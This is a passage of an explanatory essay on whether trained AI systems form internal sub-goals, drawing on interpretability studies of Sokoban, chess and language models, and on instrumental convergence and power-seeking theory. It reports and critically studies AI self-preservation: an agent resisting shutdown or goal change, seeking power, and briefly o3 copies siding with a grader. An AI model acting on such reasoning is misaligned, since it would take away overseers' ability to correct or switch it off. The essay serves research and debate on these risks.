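A system with limited computation therefore doesn't have to represent targets. If it plans each trip from scratch, it saves computation by dividing the trip into stages. But a trained network may have done much of the computation during training, and can then produce a good next step without planning the rest. The argument from limited computation applies best to unfamiliar tasks, for which training has not already supplied an answer.

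### Skills without supplied sub-goals

Reinforcement-learning systems can also learn long tasks without being given intermediate goals. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one example of the final state it should reach, such as a block in the correct bin, but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The other tasks were putting a lid on a box, inserting a peg in a hole and getting through a spiral maze.

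Random actions never succeeded at any of the arm tasks in 600,000 attempts. The system first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It did better than a version that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people, and a method that generates its own sub-goals halfway to the final goal.

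The learning method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, trains two networks that output lists of numbers. One produces φ(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the other produces ψ(s′) for a possible future state s′. The two lists should match closely if s′ tends to follow that action. The policy chooses actions whose lists match ψ(g), the list for the goal g.

"A single goal" describes how the system collected its experience. Whenever it acted, its goal was the difficult final one. But when Liu and colleagues updated the policy, they trained it to reach many different states by treating each as a goal. Nobody had selected these states as useful steps towards the final goal. Performance fell when they used only the final goal for the updates too.

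The experiment shows that people don't need to supply sub-goals, but the system may still have had some of its own. Liu and colleagues said they lacked a clear explanation of why the method worked. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later gave a partial explanation. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the policy maximises an internal reward for visiting states whose lists resemble the goal's.

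At first, almost every state resembles the goal. As the system explores an area without finding the goal, the states there come to resemble the goal less, so the system moves on to places it has not tried. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more, which guides the system back. Bastankhah and colleagues describe this as a "curriculum of subgoals".

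They tested the explanation by changing the internal lists. In a maze with four rooms, they gave a patch of floor the same list as the goal. The system visited that patch much more often, and often detoured there even on runs in which it reached the real goal. When they gave all the states in one room the opposite list, the system avoided that room. In another test, they started the system close to the goal, and it went to the nearest area that resembled the goal even when the route to the real goal was shorter.

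These results are evidence that something inside the system directs it towards intermediate places. But it heads for them because they resemble the goal, not because it has calculated that they lead there. They are more like mistaken estimates of where the goal is than like the robot's key, which looks nothing like a delivered parcel. The tests used mazes and a disc-moving puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, so they don't show whether the robot arm had an internal target such as "block in hand".

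### When the key is no longer useful

If someone leaves the door open, the parcel robot is one step from delivery when it reaches the door, with or without the key, so both states are worth 1. The key then has no instrumental value, so an optimal robot that knows the door is open will not make a detour for it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar idea to decide whether an agent intends an outcome. They ask whether another action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to produce that outcome. In one of their examples, a robot gets beans to make coffee. If the beans were certain to be there anyway, the robot could skip that step, so getting the beans was a means to making coffee.

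An engineer could try this on the parcel robot by attaching the key to it before it sets off. If the robot goes straight to the door, it was fetching the key only as a means. If it still visits the empty hook, it may have a persisting motive or it may be following a fixed route with no target, and this test can't distinguish the two. Ward and colleagues also assume that the agent adapts optimally to such changes when they infer intentions from behaviour, but a trained network may not adapt optimally.

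Training may do little to stop a robot from making useless visits to the key. Suppose the robot starts 3 steps from the door. When the door is open, the direct route takes 4 steps and is worth 0.729, while the route via the key takes 6 steps and is worth 0.590, so a robot that always fetches the key loses 0.139 on each such run. If the door is open in only one training run in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.0014 per run, and if the door is always locked, there is no loss. A robot that had perfected its behaviour on locked doors could therefore still go to the key when the door was open.

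Limited computation can also make a motive persist, as in Wang's NARS. So the same limit that makes it useful to represent the key as a target can make it hard to drop that target at the right time.

### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that AI systems that succeed at long tasks also tend to "want" things, meaning that they bring about particular outcomes from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Soares makes no claim about what is inside such a system. To illustrate this use of the word, Soares cites Yudkowsky's remark that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

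On this account, the world is too large and surprising for a system to complete a long project by following a fixed plan, so it has to return to its target after each setback. Soares adds that the target need not be the one people trained it to pursue, and that a system good at overcoming obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Commenters on the essay objected that this uses "want" in two ways. If a language model proposes good strategies for whatever task is in its prompt, a user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI usually assume that people can't control or test what the system wants. Another commenter replied that suitably prompted language models in an agent loop do want things to a degree, and that future systems would do so more.

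Soares's definition covers an agent whose target comes from its prompt. But the conclusion about resisting shutdown does not follow from the definition alone, because an agent can persistently pursue its current target and still accept a new one. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made the related point in a review of the essay that a system could want a distant outcome and also want to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

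Soares's chess example shows another limit. A chess program reliably wins against many different replies, so it counts as wanting checkmate to some extent. But one of the critics pointed out that it does nothing if its opponent turns over the board. The program can overcome obstacles only if they are moves in the game. Similarly, a parcel robot might find its way around a blocked corridor but do nothing to stop someone from switching it off.

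Some evidence connects long tasks with the abilities Soares describes. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on such tasks, and tests language-model agents on simple exercises designed to measure them. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This result is preliminary, and a more capable model might do better on both tests without either ability causing the other. The exercises also don't show whether an agent would protect its target from change.

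Even if Soares is right about final goals, the argument doesn't imply that sub-goals will persist. Overcoming obstacles often means giving up one sub-goal for another. If the key is missing, a good parcel robot will look for a spare or ask someone to open the door.

One commenter on the essay compared many human desires to a business that makes apple pies. The business opens when selling pies is profitable and closes when it isn't, without "make apple pies" becoming an aim that resists removal. Training a robot on long and varied deliveries would favour sub-goals that likewise last only while they are useful, because a robot that kept searching for a lost key while a spare hung nearby would deliver fewer parcels.

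## Evidence of sub-goals inside trained networks

We can't tell from the parcel robot's movements whether "has the key" is a target inside it or only a state with a high value. To find out, researchers examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes from a particular input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input.

Two hypothetical robots both fetch the key every time. The first compares the values of neighbouring states and moves to the highest. The second keeps a target in memory and works out how to reach it. An engineer now wants each robot to visit a distant cupboard first. In the second robot, replacing "key" with "cupboard" in memory is enough, wherever the robot starts. In the first, raising the cupboard's value has no effect until the robot is next to it, so the engineer would have to change the values along the whole route. The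 first robot would also keep returning to the cupboard as long as that cupboard's value stayed high, whereas the second would move on to its next target.

Researchers have good evidence that a network represents a sub-goal if they can identify an intermediate outcome from its activations before the network reaches it, and can redirect the network by changing that representation. To identify the outcome, they usually train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts it from the activations. The outcome might be the next room an agent will enter. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

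### Routes in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around a small maze and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. "Model-free" means that nobody gave the network a simulator for trying out moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

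The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction, and did the same for the player's own steps. These probes did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before moving.

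To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. They altered the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never go here" and to make the first square of the long route point along it. The change succeeded if the network then solved the level the long way. For the player's route, this happened in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time, with a large spread. For a box's route, the success rate was 56% in the first layer and 81% in the third, compared with 32% and 4% for random changes.

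The researchers had designed these simple levels for the purpose. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a network of the same type on hard standard levels, and also trained probes to predict which box and which marked square would come next. The F1 score in the table measures how well each probe predicted, with 100 as a perfect score. The other columns show how often changing the activations changed the network's action as intended. For box directions, the best case counts a success if any of the alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious dead end.

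| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Intended effect, average | Intended effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next marked square | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last two rows are the closest to "get the key", because they describe the next intermediate result. The probes could predict both to some extent, but changing the information they read hardly affected what the network did. The network may act on detailed routes, with "this box next" as a by-product. Or the probes may have found information that correlates with what the network uses but that the network doesn't use itself.

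Training rewarded some intermediate steps as well as the end result. The network received 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it placed on a marked square, and it lost 0.1 per step. Training did not reward it for moving a box through any particular square on the way, so the routes are better evidence than the box placements that training can produce intermediate steps nobody specified.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still replaced much of the circling with standing still. Extra computing time evidently had instrumental value, and training had taught the network to take it. The network could learn this without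 representing "more time" as a target.

### Whether the Sokoban network searches

The later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) did not use probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent future moves. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

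Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Altering the channels directly changed the player's movements as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% with the earlier probe. The probe had therefore missed part of what the network used, which is a reason not to conclude too much from the weak results for "next box".

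The researchers also traced how the network builds a route. Some weights start short pieces of path beside the boxes and marked squares. Others extend each piece one square at a time, with a bias towards straight lines. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can develop. If two routes develop for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

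Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this is a learned optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. They argue that the numbers in the channels act somewhat like a value function, because they spread information about success and failure along a route and determine which route the network takes. But the numbers don't encode a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects first, and the researchers used this to make the network take a longer one. The 2024 study had also looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none.

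The network develops and discards alternatives internally, so it meets the part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition that a bottle cap does not. Whether it also has an explicitly represented objective depends on whether the strength of a path counts as a score. The evidence for sub-goals is clearer, because the network represents places a box will pass through and these representations affect what it does. These intermediate steps do not look like persisting motives, though, since the network usually formed a better plan once researchers stopped forcing a poor one on it.

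### Future moves in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they studied the network without the search, so that it picked a move after processing the board once.

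In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The first move is good only because of the third. To test whether the network represented that third move, the researchers replaced its activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the third move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move by, on average, the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed in the altered position, the most sensitive one produced a fall equivalent to one from 50% to about 37%.

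They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The 22,500 puzzles were ones that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so these results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

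A network can also represent a future move without acting on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers counteracted this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Similarly, a parcel robot could represent the key as its next target and still walk past it because a habit learned elsewhere was stronger.

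Leela is a poor test of whether training on an end result alone produces intermediate targets. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, its developers train the network's choice of moves to match how often a search program visited each move. The network may therefore look ahead because it learned to imitate a program that does. Also, in the puzzle with the knight, the future move the network represents is the checkmate, which is the final goal. The intermediate step is the sacrifice it is about to make.

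### Sub-goals learned by imitation

A network can learn about sub-goals through prediction, without any reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded agents that visited coloured places in a set order. Some moved around a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers then trained networks to predict each agent's next action from what had happened so far. The recordings did not include the agents' goals.

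In the grid world, probes could nevertheless identify which place an agent was heading for, with more confidence as the network received more of the agent's behaviour. To test whether this information could control actions, the researchers trained one small adjustment to the network's activations for each destination. Switching on the adjustment for blue made the network produce all the movements leading to the blue place. By switching on several adjustments in turn, they could take the network through sequences that were longer than any in its training and in new orders. This is close to replacing "key" with "cupboard" in the second robot's memory.

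Kobayashi and colleagues then added a second network that learned such adjustments, and when to change them, without being told the destinations. It changed them when the recorded agents had moved on to a new destination. In one task, the system received a reward only after completing a whole sequence, and choosing individual actions at random would have succeeded about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task, but learning to choose among the adjustments succeeded.

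The agents in this experiment's recordings were already travelling from one coloured place to the next, so the networks discovered existing sub-goals rather than creating new ones to reach an end result. Much the same may be true of language models, since the people who wrote their pretraining text had sub-goals too. This makes it hard for experiments on a pretrained model to distinguish sub-goals learned by imitation from those created by later reinforcement learning.

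### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one word or piece of a word at a time, so a model could begin a line of verse before selecting its last word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found evidence that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects the rhyme first. At the line break in the middle of a couplet, they found activations that represented possible last words for the second line. They then added the activations for a different word, such as "green", at that point in 25 poems. In 70% of cases the second line ended with the added word, and the earlier part of the line often changed to lead up to it. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools missed some of its plans.

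The result does not extend to language models in general. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model tested, including one with 70 billion weights.

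Those other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it, and did not use the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced the exception in Gemma-3-27B to five components that copy the rhyme from that last word to the line break. Their main comparison used only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far larger than that margin.

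*What's the plan?* (2026) found that altering activations could change a later rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. This alone doesn't show that the model had planned the word. Even without a plan, a model would produce a different rhyme if researchers altered its stored information about the first line's last word, because it uses that information later to choose the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, they found representations of words such as "accountant" that made a model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. This ability grew with model size. When writing couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead, although they often identified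 a rhyme early.

A planned rhyme is a represented target, but a modest one. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came roughly eight words or word pieces after the line break, whereas an agent may work on a task for hours. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to such tasks by studying a language-model agent that had to find its way across a grid. It used probes to decode a rough map and plans several steps long, and the agent's actions broadly matched these. But as Ma and Rui's results show, probes alone can't establish that the agent acted on those plans.

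A full account of such a model may be a long way off. Even the detailed account of the Sokoban network leaves 21 of its 96 channels unexplained. That network has only about 1.3 million weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than the largest model Ma and Rui tested.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy must contain a *world model*, whatever the agent's internal structure. Here, a world model means estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

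Their agent receives a goal as input, and the goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules must not change. The agent must always observe the current state and choose its actions without randomness. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so the parcel robot's building would qualify only if the robot could lock the door again and put the key back.

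The proof extracts the world model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the robot's lock opens on 70% of attempts. An experimenter tells the robot to try the lock 100 times and lets it aim for either at most k openings or more than k. The robot first enters the left or the right corridor to show which goal it has chosen. If k is 40, a competent robot aims for more than 40 openings, and if k is 90, it aims for at most 90. Its choice changes when k is near 70, so the experimenter can infer the probability by varying k and watching which corridor the robot takes.

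If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered in this way, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lock, with sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the true value for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and within about 0.092 for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate. An agent needs a more accurate world model to handle longer sequences, even if it often fails.

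Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method's average error still fell as they learned to handle longer sequences. A second theorem shows that an agent that only has to bring about a result with its next action can be perfect without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. A perfect agent that has to choose between longer sequences does reveal something about them, because it must favour the sequence more likely to succeed.

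The theorem does not prove that an agent represents sub-goals. The experimenter supplies the sub-goals in the input, and Richens and colleagues state that the agent need not use its world model for planning. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could work out from the table how often the lock opens, but a robot following the table would only look up its next action.

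## Sub-goals that serve almost any final goal

Whether a robot needs the key depends on its job. A robot that waters plants in the same building needs a tap, and one that cleans windows needs a ladder. But these robots and the parcel robot all need a charged battery, and none can finish if someone switches it off halfway.

The work on Sokoban and chess supports the claim that capable AI systems form some sub-goals, but only for a few networks. Instrumental convergence is the separate claim that systems with very different final goals will form the same sub-goals. The Sokoban network's routes are not evidence for this, since a path for a box is useless outside its level.

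If convergence is real, we can make predictions about a system without knowing its goal. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found the machine and didn't know what it did could still infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because builders with many different goals might make something similar.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

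Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts, he used microeconomics to argue that any efficient goal-directed system would have four sub-goals: becoming more efficient, keeping its goal unchanged, gaining resources and avoiding being shut down. It would pursue these even if nobody had programmed it to. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes these drives as tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them.

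The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He argued that some sub-goals are convergent, meaning that they would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list consists of self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have almost any final goal.

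Much of the later dispute concerns the "therefore". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things have instrumental value for a wide range of goals, as the key does at the locked door. *Goal Pursuit* is the prediction that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

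### One end state against three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the argument for reinforcement learning. A small example shows how the proof works. A robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a lobby that leads to three rooms, and it will stay for ever in whichever room it enters. The four possible end states are therefore off, room A, room B and room C.

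Suppose nobody knows the robot's reward function, so the reward for each end state is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Suppose also that the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so that only the end state matters. An optimal robot goes wherever the reward is highest. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

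P(going right is optimal) = 3/4.

With n rooms instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms. Being off is as good on average as any one room, so the robot usually goes right only because there are more end states on that side.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as the best reward an agent could get, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three rooms is worth 3/4, so an agent that goes right is seeking power. But they also constructed an environment in which the action that gives more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for most of them it is a detour.

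The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose a reward function gives 4 for being off and 1, 2 and 3 for the three rooms, so the robot goes left. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states, and being off gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, going right is optimal. According to the theorem, when one set of end states contains a copy of the other, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

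This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they conclude that "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Their larger example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player could go left and die at once, or stay alive and reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most look nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem applies only to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent must also give weight to rewards in the distant future. If γ is 0, only the robot's next reward counts, so going left is as likely to be optimal as going right if the lobby also has a random reward.

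Counting every rearrangement equally is another strong assumption because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers don't assign rewards at random. The parcel robot's run ends on delivery, so staying on serves its goal only until then.

The result also depends on how we count end states. Suppose the robot can go left and choose which of five cupboards to be switched off in, and each cupboard counts as a separate end state with its own random reward. Going right is then optimal in only 3/8 of cases. "Off" counts as a single end state only if no goal could depend on where the robot is switched off or on what happens in the building afterwards.

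### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues warned from the start that their theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. According to a note in the paper's library catalogue entry, they later updated it to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies real systems learn.

Turner's own doubts went further. In an online discussion, a critic objected that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation, so studying one could mislead people about real agents. Turner at first defended studying optimal policies as a simplified starting point, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the objection had been a serious error. This fits Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal.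 If that argument is right, a theorem about the best policies for random reward functions does not describe what training produces. Turner still thinks the theorems may apply to a system that plans internally using its own utility function.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the result to training. They consider all the goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then prove that, in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown. As in the maze with red doors, training can leave part of the goal open. If training never involved a shutdown, the rewards may not settle how good or bad being off is.

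This answers the complaint that the original theorem ignored training. But it still assumes that training produces an agent with a goal of this kind, which a trained network may not have. Developers could also change which goals are consistent with training by including shutdowns and rewarding the agent for accepting them.

### Biases that fall short of guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found that rational choice would bias such an agent towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. These are only biases, so some agents would do the opposite. Gallow found no bias towards survival, and concluded that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent making choices that promote its own survival (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

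One way to reconcile the even odds with the 3/4 in the junction example is to count the outcomes in which the agent is shut down. The 3/4 depends on treating shutdown as a single end state, as the five cupboards show. If the world could develop in as many ways without the agent as with it, random desires need not favour survival.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". This is correct about the risk, but someone with no information might also assign 50% to each of any two options. If the probability is no higher than that, convergence adds nothing to the prediction.

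### When more power is attractive

Tarsney tries to identify when convergence does help with prediction. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility. Its utility function is unknown, so the model assigns probabilities to the possible ones. These probabilities treat all outcomes alike and rule out no utility function, except that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities.

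Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions:

- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- *Strict*: the agent is more likely to choose it.
- *Absolute*: the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Convergence is strict if the more powerful position offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. The agent can't lose by choosing the more powerful position, and it gains under some utility functions. Convergence is absolute if the more powerful position widens the range of lotteries in every direction. The agent can then improve slightly on its best lottery, whatever its preferences, by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Extra money, energy or computing power might widen the range in this way, although Tarsney notes that this requires some idealisation.

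Survival can fit the same pattern. Suppose the lobby has a switch that the robot can use to turn itself off. If the robot goes right, it can then reach all four end states, including being off. Going right is now at least as good as going left under every reward function, and strictly better in three quarters of cases. More generally, an agent that survives can often get the same result as if it had been destroyed, by doing nothing. But a robot standing idle in a corridor may block people's way, so being on and doing nothing can differ from being off in a cupboard.

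Gallow objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Tarsney agrees that the basic results are elementary, but argues that they still matter because they show when an agent would give something up to gain power. If a position widens the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

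Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof uses an example that works with four rooms. A robot will end up in one of them at random, but it can influence the odds in one of two ways. It can exclude one room, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or favour one room, giving it a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

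| Robot's final goal | Expected utility if it excludes a room | Expected utility if it favours a room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad room; the others are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 | Exclude |
| Reach one good room; the others are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Favour |

We can't predict the robot's choice without knowing whether its goal is likely to be easy or hard to satisfy. So convergence can be real without helping us predict many particular decisions.

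Tarsney thinks the argument that most final goals give an agent reason to seek power would be more predictive for superhuman agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would do worse with it than without it, and most would do better. The argument may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where many parties hold some power and seeking more has drawbacks. An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, so the argument wouldn't hold for every possible agent.

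An agent can also gain power in this sense without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. The model doesn't show how often an agent seeking power would also try to take it from people.

### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

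Omohundro and Bostrom both include keeping the same final goal in their lists of these sub-goals. The usual argument is that if a system that wants more paperclips came to want fewer, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason now to prevent the change.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject this reasoning. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing those ends for good reasons. They argue that the convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

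Suppose that on Monday the parcel robot has the goal of delivering a parcel on Tuesday, and that it lets an engineer replace this goal overnight with the goal of watering plants. On Tuesday it doesn't deliver the parcel, but it no longer has the goal of doing so. Southan, Ward and Semler hold that the robot can change its goal in this way without failing to take the means to a goal it has. They claim only that giving up a goal would not be instrumentally irrational, and do not predict that AI systems will do it.

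Critics reply that the failure happens on Monday, when the robot decides whether to let the engineer change its goal. At that point the robot still has the goal of delivering the parcel, and keeping that goal overnight is one means of getting it delivered.

Whether the robot has a reason to keep its goal depends on which goal it uses to evaluate Tuesday. Suppose it would deliver the parcel with probability 0.9 if it kept its goal, or water the plants with probability 0.99 if it accepted the new one. If it uses Monday's goal, keeping the goal is worth 0.9 and accepting the change is worth 0, since nobody would deliver the parcel. If it uses whatever goal it will have on Tuesday, keeping the goal is still worth 0.9, but accepting the change is worth 0.99. A robot that evaluates the future in this second way would have a reason to exchange any difficult goal for an easy one.

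The critics are right that if a planner evaluates all future outcomes with its present utility function, keeping that function unchanged usually has instrumental value. Southan, Ward and Semler's argument is more successful against the claim that every rational agent must evaluate the future this way. How a trained network evaluates the future depends on its training. For instance, rewarding a language-model agent for following the latest instruction should make it more likely to drop an earlier job.

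### The stronger claim in arguments about catastrophe

The conclusion that AI systems will disempower humanity requires a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, because an agent can seek only a modest amount of money or influence. The stronger claim, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Hinton's imagined system that gets rid of people to lower carbon dioxide would be an extreme case.

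A common defence of this claim is that developers will deploy systems whose goals differ from what people want, and such systems would seek power on that scale. Thorstad replies that goals can be only slightly wrong. A system that puts a little too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody expects it to take over the world. The defence requires a system that puts far too little weight on people losing control, or that values something else so highly that this loss hardly matters.

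Training has sometimes produced the wrong goal. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to pursue the keys as well. In environments with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is a persisting motive, since the agent kept seeking keys that no longer helped it. But Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the defence requires.

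Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions better than such agents do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

The refusal shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, as when the copies of o3 sided with the grader. That behaviour was nowhere near catastrophic, so it doesn't undermine Thorstad's main conclusion that the leading defences fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

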